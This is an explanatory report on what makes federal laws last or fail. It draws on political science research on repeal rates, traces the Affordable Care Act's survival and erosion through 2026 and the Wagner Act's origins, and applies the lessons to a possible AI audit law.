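- Congress repeals 10 of 100 laws in their first two years, so the hazard is 10%.
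- It repeals 9 of the remaining 90 in the next two years, so the hazard is still 10%, although 19 laws have now gone.

Anything that cuts this hazard by a quarter lowers it to 7.5%.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal programs. Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) followed major laws. Jordan Ragusa studied landmark laws and summarized his results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010). Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* (2020) is a history of repeals since 1877. These four studies counted different events and tested different political conditions.

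| Study | Event | Political conditions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Berry, Burden and Howell | The government alters or ends a program | Later change in the party makeup of Congress |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Congress amends a major law | Divided government and House–Senate disagreement at enactment |
| Ragusa | Congress repeals at least one provision of a landmark law | Divided government, at enactment and later; whether the enacting party still holds a chamber |
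| Ragusa and Birkhead | Congress passes a major repeal | Unity of the later majority and its time out of power; party split in the original vote |

### The first ten years

The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized Berry, Burden and Howell's findings in an interview with the Niskanen Center. In each of its first ten years, a federal program has a 4–5% chance of being changed or ended, including a 1% chance of being ended. Over the decade, the chance of either adds up to 33–40%. About 15% of programs end within 20 years, but those that last a decade or so are much more likely to continue unchanged.

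Ragusa found a similar pattern for laws. He took Mayhew's list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and searched a legal database for later repeals of any of their provisions. The risk of such a repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, after a law passed and then fell steadily. If AI laws followed the same pattern, one passed in 2027 would be at greatest risk around 2037, when many of the politicians who negotiated it would have left office.

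A falling hazard of repeal may mean that people have come to depend on older laws, which makes them harder to repeal. It may also mean that Congress has already repealed the fragile ones. If half the laws in a group were fragile and half were solid, the group's hazard would fall as the fragile ones were repealed, even if no single law had become safer.

Ragusa counted the loss of a single provision as a repeal, so long laws were more likely to count as repealed in his data. In 2010 he applied his model to the new health care law, which he guessed had 1,300 provisions. He estimated a 52% chance of some repeal in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House, and a 69% chance in 2013–14 if they had won full control of government by then. He cautioned that these figures were high largely because of the law's size. The model would give a short AI law a lower chance of repeal, even if that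 law were no more popular.

### Who wins power later

In Ragusa's study, divided government after a law's passage reduced the hazard of repeal by 25%. The hazard was also 20% lower while the party that passed the law still held at least one chamber. Berry, Burden and Howell also found that programs were less secure when the party makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them.

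In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched old newspapers and reference books and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per two-year Congress. Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that single-party control of the whole government only weakly predicted repeals. Repeals depended far more on whether the majority's members voted together and whether the majority had recently returned from a long period out of power, with a backlog of its rivals' laws to undo.

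Party unity makes repeal more likely when the majority has spent a long time out of power. Republicans took over Congress in 1995 after four decades without controlling both chambers. For a majority in that position, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (LegBranch, 2015) estimates that a typical increase in unity (one standard deviation) raised the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. The Republican Congresses of the late 1990s repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare program and the Glass-Steagall Act, a Depression-era banking law.

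If Republicans won back Congress in 2028, they would not be especially likely to repeal an AI law, because they held both chambers as recently as 2026 and disagree with each other about AI. Repeal would be more likely after a long period of Democratic control, particularly if Democratic ownership of AI safety had united Republicans against it.

Ragusa and Birkhead also found that tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, which suggests that the computing tax Democrats could pass through reconciliation would be vulnerable. Stuart Kasdin, whom the Niskanen Center also interviewed, found that using the tax code can help a program survive. The two results probably reflect different uses of the tax code. People who benefit from a tax break will fight to keep it, while a computing tax would mostly affect those who pay it, and they would want it repealed.

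### Who passed the law

The evidence on how a law's passage affects its durability is less consistent. Maltzman and Shipan found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified coalitions, which can protect their policies against future change. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, but only when he followed the laws for long enough.

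The findings may conflict because the studies counted different things. A compromise between a president and a hostile Congress may leave gaps that later Congresses fill, so the law could change often without being repealed, and some of those changes would strengthen it. Supporters of a modest AI reporting law might welcome several amendments if each added a requirement.

Neither result tests party-line voting, because a law can pass under unified government with votes from both parties. The most direct evidence comes from *Congress in Reverse*, as Patashnik described it to the Niskanen Center. Congress was more likely to repeal a law that the entire majority party had supported than one that half of each party had supported, regardless of the total number of votes. He did not say how large the difference was. He attributes it to the fact that a party that lined up against a bill tends to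 stay angry about it, and that parties are very good at mobilizing opposition.

But party ownership may also give a law better defenders. Ragusa argues that a party treats the laws it passes on its own issues as part of its brand and will resist repeal even when a law is defective, partly to deny the other side a win. Ragusa and Birkhead compared new laws, amendments, reauthorizations, appropriations and repeals over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, which gives a law's defenders an advantage. Democratic ownership might therefore give an AI law more opponents in Congress while making Democrats less willing to trade it away.

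Two of the largest repeal campaigns in American history also went against the expected pattern of one-party laws being repealed sooner. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) compared the campaigns against Prohibition, part of the Taft-Hartley labor law and the Affordable Care Act. The Prohibition amendment had a nonpartisan origin, and party seems to have played no role in how Congress handled it. It also needed much broader support than an ordinary law: two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states. The country repealed it in 1933, 14 years after ratifying it. The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed alone, survived a repeal campaign that peaked in 2017.

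Mayhew and Yan chose these cases because the fights over them were intense, so the cases can't show how often bipartisan measures fail. Prohibition does show that broad agreement at the start can't keep a policy from failing when people refuse to obey it. Its opponents in Congress had argued against it mainly on the grounds of enforcement.

### Comparing unlike laws

Even a reliable difference in repeal rates would not prove that winning votes from the other party protects a law. Parties tend to pass laws alone when the other party strongly dislikes the contents, and that dislike can later lead to repeal. If a sponsor persuaded a few Republicans to vote for an unchanged AI bill, other Republicans might be just as eager to repeal it.

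One-party laws may also be more ambitious, since majorities usually win the other side's votes by dropping contentious provisions. Suppose a party-line AI law imposed ten duties on companies and Congress later repealed four of them. A bipartisan version might have imposed only four duties, all of which survived. The party-line law would do worse in a survival study, even though it left six duties in force instead of four. The bipartisan law would be stronger if it included the most important duty and Congress had repealed that duty from the party-line law, but a count of repeals can't distinguish those cases.

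Selection could also make party-line laws look safer from repeal than they are. Many partisan proposals fail because the majority party can't agree on them, so those that pass may have unusually committed supporters. An AI law that Democrats barely held together to pass might have weaker defenders than past party-line laws did.

A better test would compare similar laws that passed with different levels of bipartisan support, but researchers have few party-line laws to study. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examined votes on every law from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s.

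### What keeps a reform in place

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* argues that the political fight over a law continues after it passes. The majority that enacted the law eventually loses power, and the interest groups that lost can regroup. Whether the law lasts depends largely on policy feedback, which is the law's effect on the interests and opinions that later sustain or undermine it.

He told the Niskanen Center that durable policies give some group a stake in keeping them, lead people or companies to make investments that would lose value if the policies ended, and divide their opponents. A later politician who dislikes such a policy then finds it hard to reverse. The law professors Levinson and Sachs argue that a party can entrench its policies this way without changing the formal rules for repeal.

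An audit law could create this kind of support. Auditing firms would hire staff, sell their services to AI companies and lobby to keep the requirement. A large AI company that had already paid for a compliance department might also want its smaller rivals to bear the same cost. Vance objects to AI regulation partly because it could protect big companies in this way, so the protection that helped the law last would also give Republicans a reason to attack it.

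In other respects AI safety fits Patashnik's description of a vulnerable policy. He and Kent Weaver argue that a law is likely to run into trouble if its benefits are spread thinly across the public while its early costs fall heavily on particular groups. An audit law would somewhat lower everyone's risk of disaster, but a few very rich companies would pay for it. If the law prevented a disaster, voters wouldn't notice. Patashnik similarly argues that public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease do a lot of good but attract few enthusiastic supporters.

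He also doubts that polls taken when a law passes reliably predict whether it will last. Voters often have no firm opinion about a complex law until they see its effects, but interest groups recognize the costs even when Congress hides them in technical rules. The large majorities that now favor AI regulation may therefore protect an AI law less than an organized group with money at stake would.

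Patashnik thinks support from a party's activists matters because they will monitor how officials carry out a law and lobby to defend it. A quiet agreement between party leaders might leave an AI law without such activists. A campaign that made AI safety a Democratic cause would probably mobilize them, though it would also mobilize opponents.

Feedback can also lead to a law's repeal. In 1988 President Reagan signed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which had wide support in both parties. It charged many older Americans a new tax to pay for benefits that some of them already had. They protested, and Congress repealed the program the next year, according to Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*. Support from both parties did not stop voters from turning against a law whose costs they felt immediately.

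Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that political scientists have paid too little attention to how fragile existing policies can be. Some of this fragility can come from deals that help a bill through Congress but make the law easier to undo. Scheffler (2024), writing about the health care law, calls these "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs". For instance, sponsors of an AI bill might delay audits for three years to reduce industry opposition. Companies would then have three years to lobby for repeal before any auditor's business depended on the law.

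Patashnik advises that programs without a strong natural constituency be made as permanent as possible, or at least last ten years. Funding the federal testing center for ten years would follow that advice, though a later majority could still take back the unspent money.

### Losing force without repeal

After the 2024 election, Ragusa predicted that the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats had passed alone in 2022, had a good chance of surviving. He reasoned that companies stood to lose billions of dollars and that many of the beneficiaries were in Republican districts. Congress cut the subsidies back sharply in July 2025. Ragusa had warned that his argument concerned formal repeal and that Congress could undo a law in other ways. A low repeal rate therefore doesn't rule out deep cuts to laws that stay on the books.

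A law can also fail because officials don't update it to fit new circumstances, which Galvin and Hacker call policy drift. AI laws are especially prone to drift because the technology changes quickly. For example, a law might cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less, the law would stop covering some of the systems it was meant for, even if its opponents lacked the votes to repeal it.

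Ragusa found that repeal was less likely when the parties were further apart, presumably because a divided Congress struggles to pass anything. That also makes it harder for Congress to update an AI law, which raises the risk that the law drifts out of date. Lawmakers could leave the details to an agency, which can revise its rules without a new law, but agency rules are easier to overturn than statutes.

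### Executive orders and agency rules

Executive orders are even easier to undo than statutes, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's AI order. Many still outlast the presidents who signed them, but the political scientist Sharece Thrower found that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors whose politics differ from their own. An order on AI safety might last through several presidents who agreed with it and then be revoked on the first day of one who didn't, whereas a statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

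Agency rules have some of a statute's protection, since officials normally have to go through a formal process to withdraw them. But under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration by a simple majority in each chamber. The outgoing president is no longer in office to veto this, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* explains. Suppose a Democratic president signed an audit law in 2029 and the agency finished its testing standards in late 2032. If Republicans won the White House and both chambers that November, they could cancel the standards with 51 Senate votes. The law would still require audits, but there would be no standards for what auditors had to check.

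## Why did the Affordable Care Act survive?

The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed alone in 2010, survived mainly because repeal would have taken health insurance from millions of people, and Republicans never agreed on what those people should get instead. Senate rules also protected some of its most popular parts, and two of the most serious threats to the law each failed by one vote. Later changes have still weakened it considerably, and the deepest cuts came in 2025.

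### What the law did and how it passed

The law expanded insurance in two main ways. It paid states to open Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to nearly all adults earning up to 138% of the poverty level. People who earned more could buy private plans on new online marketplaces, with tax credits to cover part of the premium. Insurers could no longer turn away people with existing conditions or charge them more, and young adults could stay on a parent's plan until they turned 26. The individual mandate required most Americans to have coverage or pay a penalty, so that healthy people wouldn't wait until they fell ill to buy insurance. New taxes and lower Medicare payments covered much of the law's cost.

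Most Americans already had insurance, and *The US Affordable Care Act* (McIntyre and Song, 2019) points out that their plans hardly changed. So most voters had no obvious reason to be grateful for the law.

The House passed its version in November 2009 by 220 votes to 215, with one Republican in favor. The Senate passed a different bill on December 24 by 60 to 39. All 58 Democrats and the two independents who sat with them voted yes, and they had needed all 60 votes to end the Republican filibuster.

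Four weeks later Scott Brown, a Republican, won the Massachusetts seat that Edward Kennedy had held until his death. That left Democrats with 59 senators, too few to pass a compromise between the House and Senate versions. Nearly everyone took this to be the end of the reform, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Time to step up fight against ACA repeal*. But the House passed the Senate's bill unchanged on March 21, 2010, by 219 to 212, with 34 Democrats and every Republican voting against it. Congress then used reconciliation to pass a second bill with the changes to taxes and subsidies that House Democrats wanted. The Senate approved it by 56 to 43.

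Sixty senators passed the Affordable Care Act's rules for insurers, and reconciliation only adjusted taxes and spending. If Democrats had started with 59 seats, they could probably have passed the subsidies but not the ban on turning away sick customers.

### The courts and the states

Scheffler counts more than 2,000 legal challenges in the law's first decade and over 70 attempts at repeal in Congress. The House votes were mostly symbolic while Obama was president, though one repeal bill reached him in January 2016 and he vetoed it.

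The Supreme Court was the greater danger in those years. In 2012 it upheld the individual mandate as a tax by 5 to 4, with Chief Justice John Roberts, a conservative, casting the deciding vote. But seven justices ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold a state's existing Medicaid money to make it expand the program, so the expansion became optional for states.

Many Republican states refused the Medicaid expansion, even though the federal government would pay at least 90% of the cost. In August 2017, 19 states were still refusing, according to a commentary that the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money reproduced. By 2025 the number had fallen to ten. In seven of the nine states that joined, voters approved the expansion in ballot measures, usually over the objections of Republican officials. States might hold out just as long if they were offered grants to adopt AI audits.

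The next major case, *King v. Burwell*, concerned a few words in the law that seemed to allow tax credits only on marketplaces set up by states. In 2015 the Court ruled 6–3 that people in the 34 states using the federal marketplace could also receive the credits, which preserved subsidies for 6.4 million people. Most of them lived in conservative states. Outside the Beltway's *The Politics Of Obamacare After King v. Burwell* quotes press reports that described Republican leaders as privately relieved not to have to find a solution for these people.

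Another serious legal challenge followed the ruling, although Oberlander and Patashnik (2015) had written after it, in *Conservatives worry that Obamacare is a 'super-statute.' It isn't quite one yet*, that the last one was over. When Congress later cut the mandate penalty to zero, Texas and other states argued that the mandate no longer counted as a tax and that the whole law had to fall with it. A federal judge in Texas agreed. The Supreme Court rejected the case 7 to 2 in 2021, holding that a requirement nobody could enforce had not harmed the plaintiffs. The law professor Nicholas Bagley, in *Constitutional Culture, Partisan Politics, and the Failed Campaign*, cautions against reading that lopsided vote as proof that the outcome was inevitable.

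### July 2017

The 2016 election gave Republicans the presidency and both chambers of Congress, with 52 seats in the Senate. They had promised in four election campaigns to repeal the Affordable Care Act, and reconciliation would let them repeal much of it with the votes of 50 senators and the vice president.

According to *Mercy and Malice*, an insider's account of the repeal effort, House leaders had to call off a vote in March, shortly after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 24 million people would lose insurance under their bill. Prospect's *Obamacare Republican rage runs into a dead end* reports that a poor person nearing retirement would have paid almost $13,000 more in premiums, about half their income. Trump's voters had told focus groups that they expected lower premiums and better coverage. The House passed a revised bill in May, 217 to 213.

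The Senate then voted on three versions in four days.

| Date | Proposal | Vote | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Replace the law and cut Medicaid deeply | 43–57 | 9 |
| July 26 | Repeal most of the coverage expansion after two years, with no replacement | 45–55 | 7 |
| July 28 | End the mandate penalties and little else | 49–51 | 3 |

John McCain, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski defeated the last repeal bill. Most accounts of the law's survival focus on McCain's surprise vote. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2023), in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, write that the Senate came within one vote of "eviscerating critical parts" of the law.

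The bill that nearly passed, however, left the Medicaid expansion and the tax credits alone, and the two proposals that targeted them lost by wider margins. The narrow bill still put both at risk, because passing it would have opened talks with the House in which the deeper cuts could return. Several Republican senators, including Lindsey Graham, had said they would vote for it only if the House promised not to pass it as it stood. McCain's vote prevented those talks, and nobody knows whether they would have produced a law.

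That December Republicans used reconciliation again, for a tax bill, and set the mandate penalty at zero from 2019. The mandate was unpopular, and few people thought they benefited from it. Removing the penalty would also save the government roughly $300 billion over ten years, because fewer people would claim subsidies, and Republicans needed the money for their tax cuts.

### Who stood in the way

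Repeal had few organized supporters. Community Catalyst's *The Takeaway* lists doctors, hospitals, insurers, unions, the retirees' group AARP and the Medicaid directors of all 50 states among repeal's opponents, while drug companies kept quiet. Community Catalyst itself campaigned against repeal, but hospitals and insurers had clear reasons to oppose it. Hospitals would have treated more patients who couldn't pay, and insurers would have lost customers whose premiums the government subsidized.

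According to *Trump and the Affordable Care Act* (2018), most Republican governors backed their party instead of defending coverage in their states, although a significant minority obstructed the repeal effort. The Senate votes suggest that Medicaid money mattered to some senators. Of the seven Republicans who opposed repeal on July 26, five came from states that had expanded Medicaid. Three of those five (Shelley Moore Capito, Dean Heller and Rob Portman) then voted for the narrow bill that left Medicaid unchanged.

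Republicans also disagreed about what should come next. While Obama could veto repeal, they could all vote for it without anyone losing coverage. In 2017 they had to agree on a bill that could become law. Some of the nine who opposed the July 25 bill, such as Collins, thought it cut too much, while Rand Paul and Mike Lee thought it kept too much of the law. *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan, 2019) argues that the law's complexity makes it difficult to replace the unpopular provisions without also undermining the popular ones. For example, covering people who are already ill is popular, but somebody has to pay for it.

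The Byrd rule also limited what Republicans could repeal through reconciliation. They could end subsidies but not most of the rules for insurers. Without subsidies, insurers would still have had to accept every sick applicant, with fewer healthy customers to share the cost. That explains why the ban on turning people away was fairly safe, but not why the Medicaid expansion survived, since 50 Republican senators and the vice president could have ended it.

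### Why Republicans kept trying

In 1994 Paul Pierson argued that established welfare programs are hard to repeal, even for hostile governments, because people who stand to lose a benefit notice it and are easy to mobilize. *Why Republicans will always struggle to repeal Obamacare* (2017) applies his argument to the failure of repeal in the July votes. It also notes that fewer than 30% of the public supported the Senate's bill. On Pierson's original theory, politicians should have avoided such an unpopular fight.

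In a later article about this near miss, *The Dog Almost Barked*, Pierson and Jacob Hacker argue that the Republican Party has changed. According to a summary by the political science site Good Authority, they say activist groups and big donors now push conservatives to keep fighting social programs even when defeat seems likely. If that is right, public support protects a law less than it once did.

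*After Defeat*, by Eric Patashnik and Jonathan Oberlander, compares conservative resistance to the Affordable Care Act with earlier resistance to Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid. It attributes the differences to shifts in conservative ideology, to who controlled which institutions, and to the effects of the programs themselves. These factors help explain why opponents saw a moderately designed law as a threat and kept fighting it through several elections. Good Authority also points to financing. Workers pay into Social Security through payroll taxes and feel they have earned its benefits, whereas taxes on the wealthy fund much of what the Affordable Care Act provides.

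So moderation didn't prevent a partisan fight. It is also not clear that Democrats had a bipartisan alternative. Senators from both parties negotiated for months in 2009, but only one Republican, Olympia Snowe of Maine, voted for the bill in committee, and she then voted against it on the Senate floor.

### What the threat did to public opinion

The people who wrote the law expected the public to like it once they knew it. *Unraveling from Within*, Oberlander and Kent Weaver's study of why this didn't happen, quotes Obama's adviser David Axelrod predicting in 2010 that Americans would be "very, very happy with it". *Challenges facing the United States of America in implementing universal coverage* cites a July 2014 poll in which 37% supported the law and 53% opposed it, even though millions of people had gained insurance by then.

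Opinion of the Affordable Care Act improved in 2017, while Congress was trying to repeal it. Suzanne Mettler, Lawrence Jacobs and Ling Zhu could track the change because they had been interviewing the same people since 2010. They started with 1,200 adults, including an extra sample of 200 people with low incomes, and interviewed them every two years until 2018. Each time, they asked people to rate the law from 1 (strongly unfavorable) to 9 (strongly favorable). They used a statistical model to predict each rating from the person's previous rating, party, income and experience of the law, and tested whether these relationships were different in 2018.

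Strong Republicans' predicted rating of the Affordable Care Act rose from about 3 before 2018 to about 4 that year. Democrats were already near 6 and moved less, so the effect of party on the ratings shrank by about a fifth. Ratings rose about two-thirds of a point more among people with incomes under $35,000 than among everyone else. The largest rise was among people who had said the law did nothing for their own access to care. By 2018 they rated it about as highly as those who said it had helped them a great deal.

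Mettler and colleagues think that the threat of repeal made people notice benefits they had taken for granted, and that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. The threat also led strong Democrats to give health care much more weight in choosing candidates in 2018 than before, and strong Republicans to give it less.

The study's main weakness is that it measures the threat only by whether the year was 2018. Anything else that was different that year, such as Obama's absence from office or Trump's unpopularity, would look like an effect of the threat. Attitudes to Social Security and immigration showed no similar shift, which makes a general change of mood less likely but doesn't rule out changes specific to health care. Only 44% of the original sample answered all five surveys. The 2018 interviews also took place more than a year after the Senate vote, so they can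 show that the repeal attempt made the law more popular but not that the law's popularity defeated the repeal.

In *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks*, however, Campbell (2020) judged the law's effects on mass politics to be modest and sometimes temporary.

KFF, a health research organization, has polled on the law since it passed. Its *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024, since updated) reports that more people have viewed the law favorably than unfavorably ever since the repeal attempt. The update and *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (KFF, 2026) both show that the parties remain very far apart on the law.

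| Favorable view of the law | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 58% | 61% |
| Democrats | 91% | 90% |
| Independents | 62% | 64% |
| Republicans | 23% at most | 32% |

The January figure for Republicans is the share left after subtracting the 77% who viewed the law unfavorably. The 58-point gap in March, after sixteen years of benefits to people in both parties, suggests that a law's party label can keep shaping opinion almost regardless of people's experience with the law.

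The Affordable Care Act's provisions are much more popular than the law as a whole. About half of Republicans told KFF in February 2024 that it was "very important" to keep the protections for people with existing conditions. But only 39% of adults knew that the law stops insurers from refusing to cover these people, down from about 70% in 2010. Voters now treat the protection as normal and have forgotten where it came from, which may help protect it from repeal but does little for the law's reputation.

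### Cuts without repeal

The first Trump administration tried to weaken the law through the agencies that ran it. Officials cut the advertising budget for enrollment by 90%, shortened the sign-up period, and in October 2017 stopped reimbursing insurers for discounts the law required them to give poorer customers. Insurers recovered the money by raising premiums. Since the law's tax credits rise with premiums, the government paid most of the increase, and many customers found cheaper plans than before. The marketplaces also survived the loss of the mandate penalty, which many experts had thought essential.

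Republicans did more damage in 2025. The tax and spending law Trump signed that July requires most adults in the Medicaid expansion to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. The requirement is due to reach most states by January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the whole law would cut federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. Capito and Murkowski voted for the law, though both had voted against repeal on July 26, 2017.

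Hospitals objected in 2025 as they had in 2017, and by then more states had Medicaid money to lose, but the attack took a different form. The expansion remained law, the work requirement would not take effect until after the midterms, and Republicans could describe it as a test of effort. They had also put it in a bill that prevented a large tax increase, which made voting no politically risky for any Republican. Paton (2025), in *What a State*, describes the bill as "chipping away" by people who had learned from the failure of 2017.

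The other loss required no vote. Democrats had made the premium tax credits more generous in 2021 and extended the increase in 2022, both times through reconciliation and for a limited period, and the increase expired at the end of 2025. That autumn Democrats refused to fund the government without an extension, and most of it shut down for 43 days. In December a three-year extension won 51 votes in the Senate, four of them Republican, but it needed 60 to overcome the filibuster, which had protected the rules for insurers in 2017.

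Republican voters' support for extending the credits fell during that dispute, from 59% in September to 50% by early November, according to BenefitsPRO's *Public divided about extending ACA enhanced tax credits* (2025). Among supporters of Trump's movement, it fell from 57% to 44%. In January, 63% of Republicans said Congress had done the right thing by letting the credits lapse, according to BenefitsPRO's *Health care affordability emerges as top voter anxiety ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026). This looks much like what Cohen found with his welfare plans. A benefit that most Republicans supported became a Democratic demand in a very public fight, and a good number of them stopped supporting it. Still, half wanted the extension even in the middle of the shutdown.

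Before the credits lapsed, KFF's *Higher premium payments could await most Marketplace enrollees* (2025) forecast that recipients who kept the same plan would pay an average of $1,904 a year, up from $888. Sign-ups for 2026 fell by 1.2 million. More people dropped out when the bills arrived, and by February about 19.2 million had active coverage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Affordable Care Act changes* (2026). Estimates of the full drop from a year earlier range from 2.6 million (Black Enterprise's *Obamacare Costs Climb Making Public Healthcare Unaffordable For Many*, 2026) to about 3 million (The Pulse of NH's *With premiums on the rise*, 2026).

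In August the administration canceled the policies of another 760,000 people whom it suspected of improper enrollment. A small number have regained coverage, according to KIOS's *It's ACA open enrollment time* (2026). Premiums for mid-tier plans will rise by an average of 13% in 2027. Cigna is leaving all 11 states where it sells marketplace plans, which affects more than 350,000 customers. Sign-ups for 2027 run until mid-January, and analysts expect enrollment to fall again.

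This may have hurt Republicans in November, when midterm voters preferred Democrats on health care by 19 points, according to KFF's *Public Opinion*. Neither party has nearly as clear a lead on AI. But the election came ten months after the credits ended, and Trump could veto a bill to restore them.

### What is left

By December 2026 the main provisions had fared as follows.

| Provision | Status |
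|---|---|
| Ban on refusing or overcharging people with existing conditions | In force |
| Coverage on a parent's plan until 26 | In force |
| Original premium tax credits | In force, but many legal immigrants lose them in 2027 |
| Medicaid expansion | In force in 40 states, with work requirements on the way |
| Larger tax credits, added in 2021 | Expired at the end of 2025 |
| Individual mandate | Still law, with no penalty since 2019 |
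| Taxes on insurers, medical devices and costly employer plans | Repealed in 2019 |
| Board to limit Medicare spending | Repealed in 2018, before it had any members |
| Public long-term care insurance | Repealed in 2013, before it began |

The provisions in this table that date from 2010 all passed on the same party-line votes, so party-line passage can't be why some lasted and others didn't. The ones still working mostly give people money or coverage. Those that Congress removed either imposed a burden on somebody or had not yet helped anybody. Democrats supported several of these repeals. For example, a spending bill backed by both parties repealed the three taxes, after years of lobbying by the industries and unions that opposed them. This is a bad sign for a tax on AI computing, whichever party passed it.

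### Design and luck

The law's design contributed more to its survival than the narrow defeat of repeal in July 2017 suggests. It explains why the bills that would have ended the Medicaid expansion lost by more than the bill that kept it, and why the marketplaces survived an administration that wanted them to fail. It also put the main benefits in place in January 2014, when Obama had three years left in office, so millions of people had something to lose before a president who would sign a repeal took office.

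But the design could do that only because the law survived until 2014, which was partly luck. If Roberts had voted the other way in 2012, the Court would probably have struck down the entire law, as the four dissenting justices wanted, before most people had benefited from it. If Mitt Romney had won the presidency that November, Republicans could have tried to repeal the subsidies before anyone was using them. Kennedy's death in August 2009 nearly killed the bill, and would have if he had died a few months earlier and Brown had taken the seat before the Senate voted in December.

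## How much of the Wagner Act survived Taft-Hartley?

Most of the Wagner Act's structure survived the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Workers kept the right to form a union, and the board that protects that right stayed in place. But unions lost some of their strongest ways to recruit members and pressure employers, and no later Congress has restored them. Republicans led the effort to pass the law after winning both chambers in 1946, but they needed Democratic votes to override President Truman's veto, and most of those votes came from the South.

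### What the 1935 law did

Before the New Deal, an employer could usually fire a worker for joining a union. A 1933 law promised workers the right to organize, but the two boards that handled complaints under it had little power to enforce it. Senator Robert Wagner, a New York Democrat, wrote the National Labor Relations Act to fix this, according to the NLRB's *1935 passage of the Wagner Act*.

Section 7 of the Wagner Act gave most private-sector workers the right to form unions, bargain as a group and strike. Employers could no longer interfere with those rights, set up unions they controlled, discriminate against union members, or punish workers for filing charges. They also had to bargain with any union that a majority of their workers had chosen. That union then represented all of those workers, including the ones who had voted against it.

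A new three-member National Labor Relations Board enforced these rules and ran the elections. When a worker filed a charge, the board's staff investigated, and a hearing followed if the charge seemed sound. The board could then order the employer to change its conduct and to rehire fired workers with back pay. It could not impose fines, and an employer could ignore an order until a federal appeals court enforced it.

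### Was it one party's law?

The Wagner Act had bipartisan support in the Senate, which approved it on May 16, 1935, by 63 votes to 12. Democrats voted 49 to 4 in favor and Republicans 12 to 8, and the other two yes votes came from senators of smaller parties. The House did not record its vote, so nobody can say how Republicans there would have divided. Many accounts treat the act as a Democratic law. A Democrat wrote it, a Democratic Congress passed it, and a Democratic president signed it.

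Two days before the Senate voted on the Wagner bill, President Roosevelt told reporters he had given it no thought, according to Teaching American History's *Speech on the National Labor Relations Act*. The *Speech* page attributes his silence to opposition from Republicans and some Southern Democrats. He endorsed the bill only after the Senate vote. If Frances Lee is right that presidents divide the Senate, his silence may have made it easier for Republicans to vote yes.

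Support for the law was also weaker than the vote suggested. *The Unsolid South* (Caughey 2018) reports that many Southern members expected the Supreme Court to strike the law down, so voting yes carried little risk. They also saw unions as mainly a concern of the industrial states. Only three Southern senators voted no. In the House, Eugene Cox of Georgia called the bill "the most terrible threat" yet to the division of power between Washington and the states. Cox sat on the Rules Committee, which decides which bills reach the floor, but he did not try to stop it there.

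### Farm and domestic workers

The Wagner Act excluded farm laborers and domestic servants, who made up a large share of Black workers in the South. The usual explanation is that Southern Democrats demanded this in exchange for their votes. Caughey writes that Southern members of Congress supported New Deal programs on condition that the federal government interfere as little as possible with the region's racial and economic order.

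The Nation's *The Southern Paradox* argues that protections for labor organizers would not have become law without the votes of Southern segregationists. The Senate count supports a narrower claim, that Southern Democrats could probably have blocked the Wagner Act even though its sponsors did not need them for a majority. The 11 states of the former Confederacy had 22 senators, three of whom voted no. Even if the other 19 all voted yes, the bill would still have had a majority, 44 to 31, had they switched. But 31 opponents could have kept a filibuster going, because ending debate then took two-thirds of those voting.

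Rader (2023), in *Delineating Agriculture and Industry*, questions whether deference to Southern Democrats explains the exclusion of farm workers. Caughey's research gives one reason for doubt. He finds that farming areas throughout the country were especially hostile to unions, so members from rural districts in the Midwest or California might have wanted the same exclusion. Rural hostility to unions would not explain why Congress also left out domestic servants.

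The exclusion of farm and domestic workers may have been meant to win Southern Democrats' support. Within a few years most Southern Democrats were voting against unions, yet the law still excludes those workers today. An exemption written into an AI law to win over a few senators could also remain long after those senators had stopped supporting the law.

### Employers, unions and strikes

In September 1935, 58 lawyers working with the American Liberty League, a conservative group funded by big businessmen, declared the Wagner Act unconstitutional. Many companies defied the National Labor Relations Board, and dozens sued to stop its hearings. The dispute reached the Supreme Court after Jones & Laughlin Steel fired ten union supporters at its mill in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and refused to take them back. On April 12, 1937, the Court upheld the law by 5 to 4, the same margin by which it later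 upheld the Affordable Care Act.

In the winter of 1936–37, before the ruling, members of the new auto workers' union occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days, until the company recognized the union. By staying inside, the strikers kept the company from replacing them. This tactic, the sit-down strike, spread to other industries.

Union membership rose from under four million in 1935 to more than 14 million in 1945. Schlager Group's *National Labor Relations Act* reports that unions went from being almost absent in mass production to representing most of its workers within a few years. The law had thus created a large organized group with strong reason to defend it, and Eric Patashnik thinks this kind of policy feedback makes a reform last.

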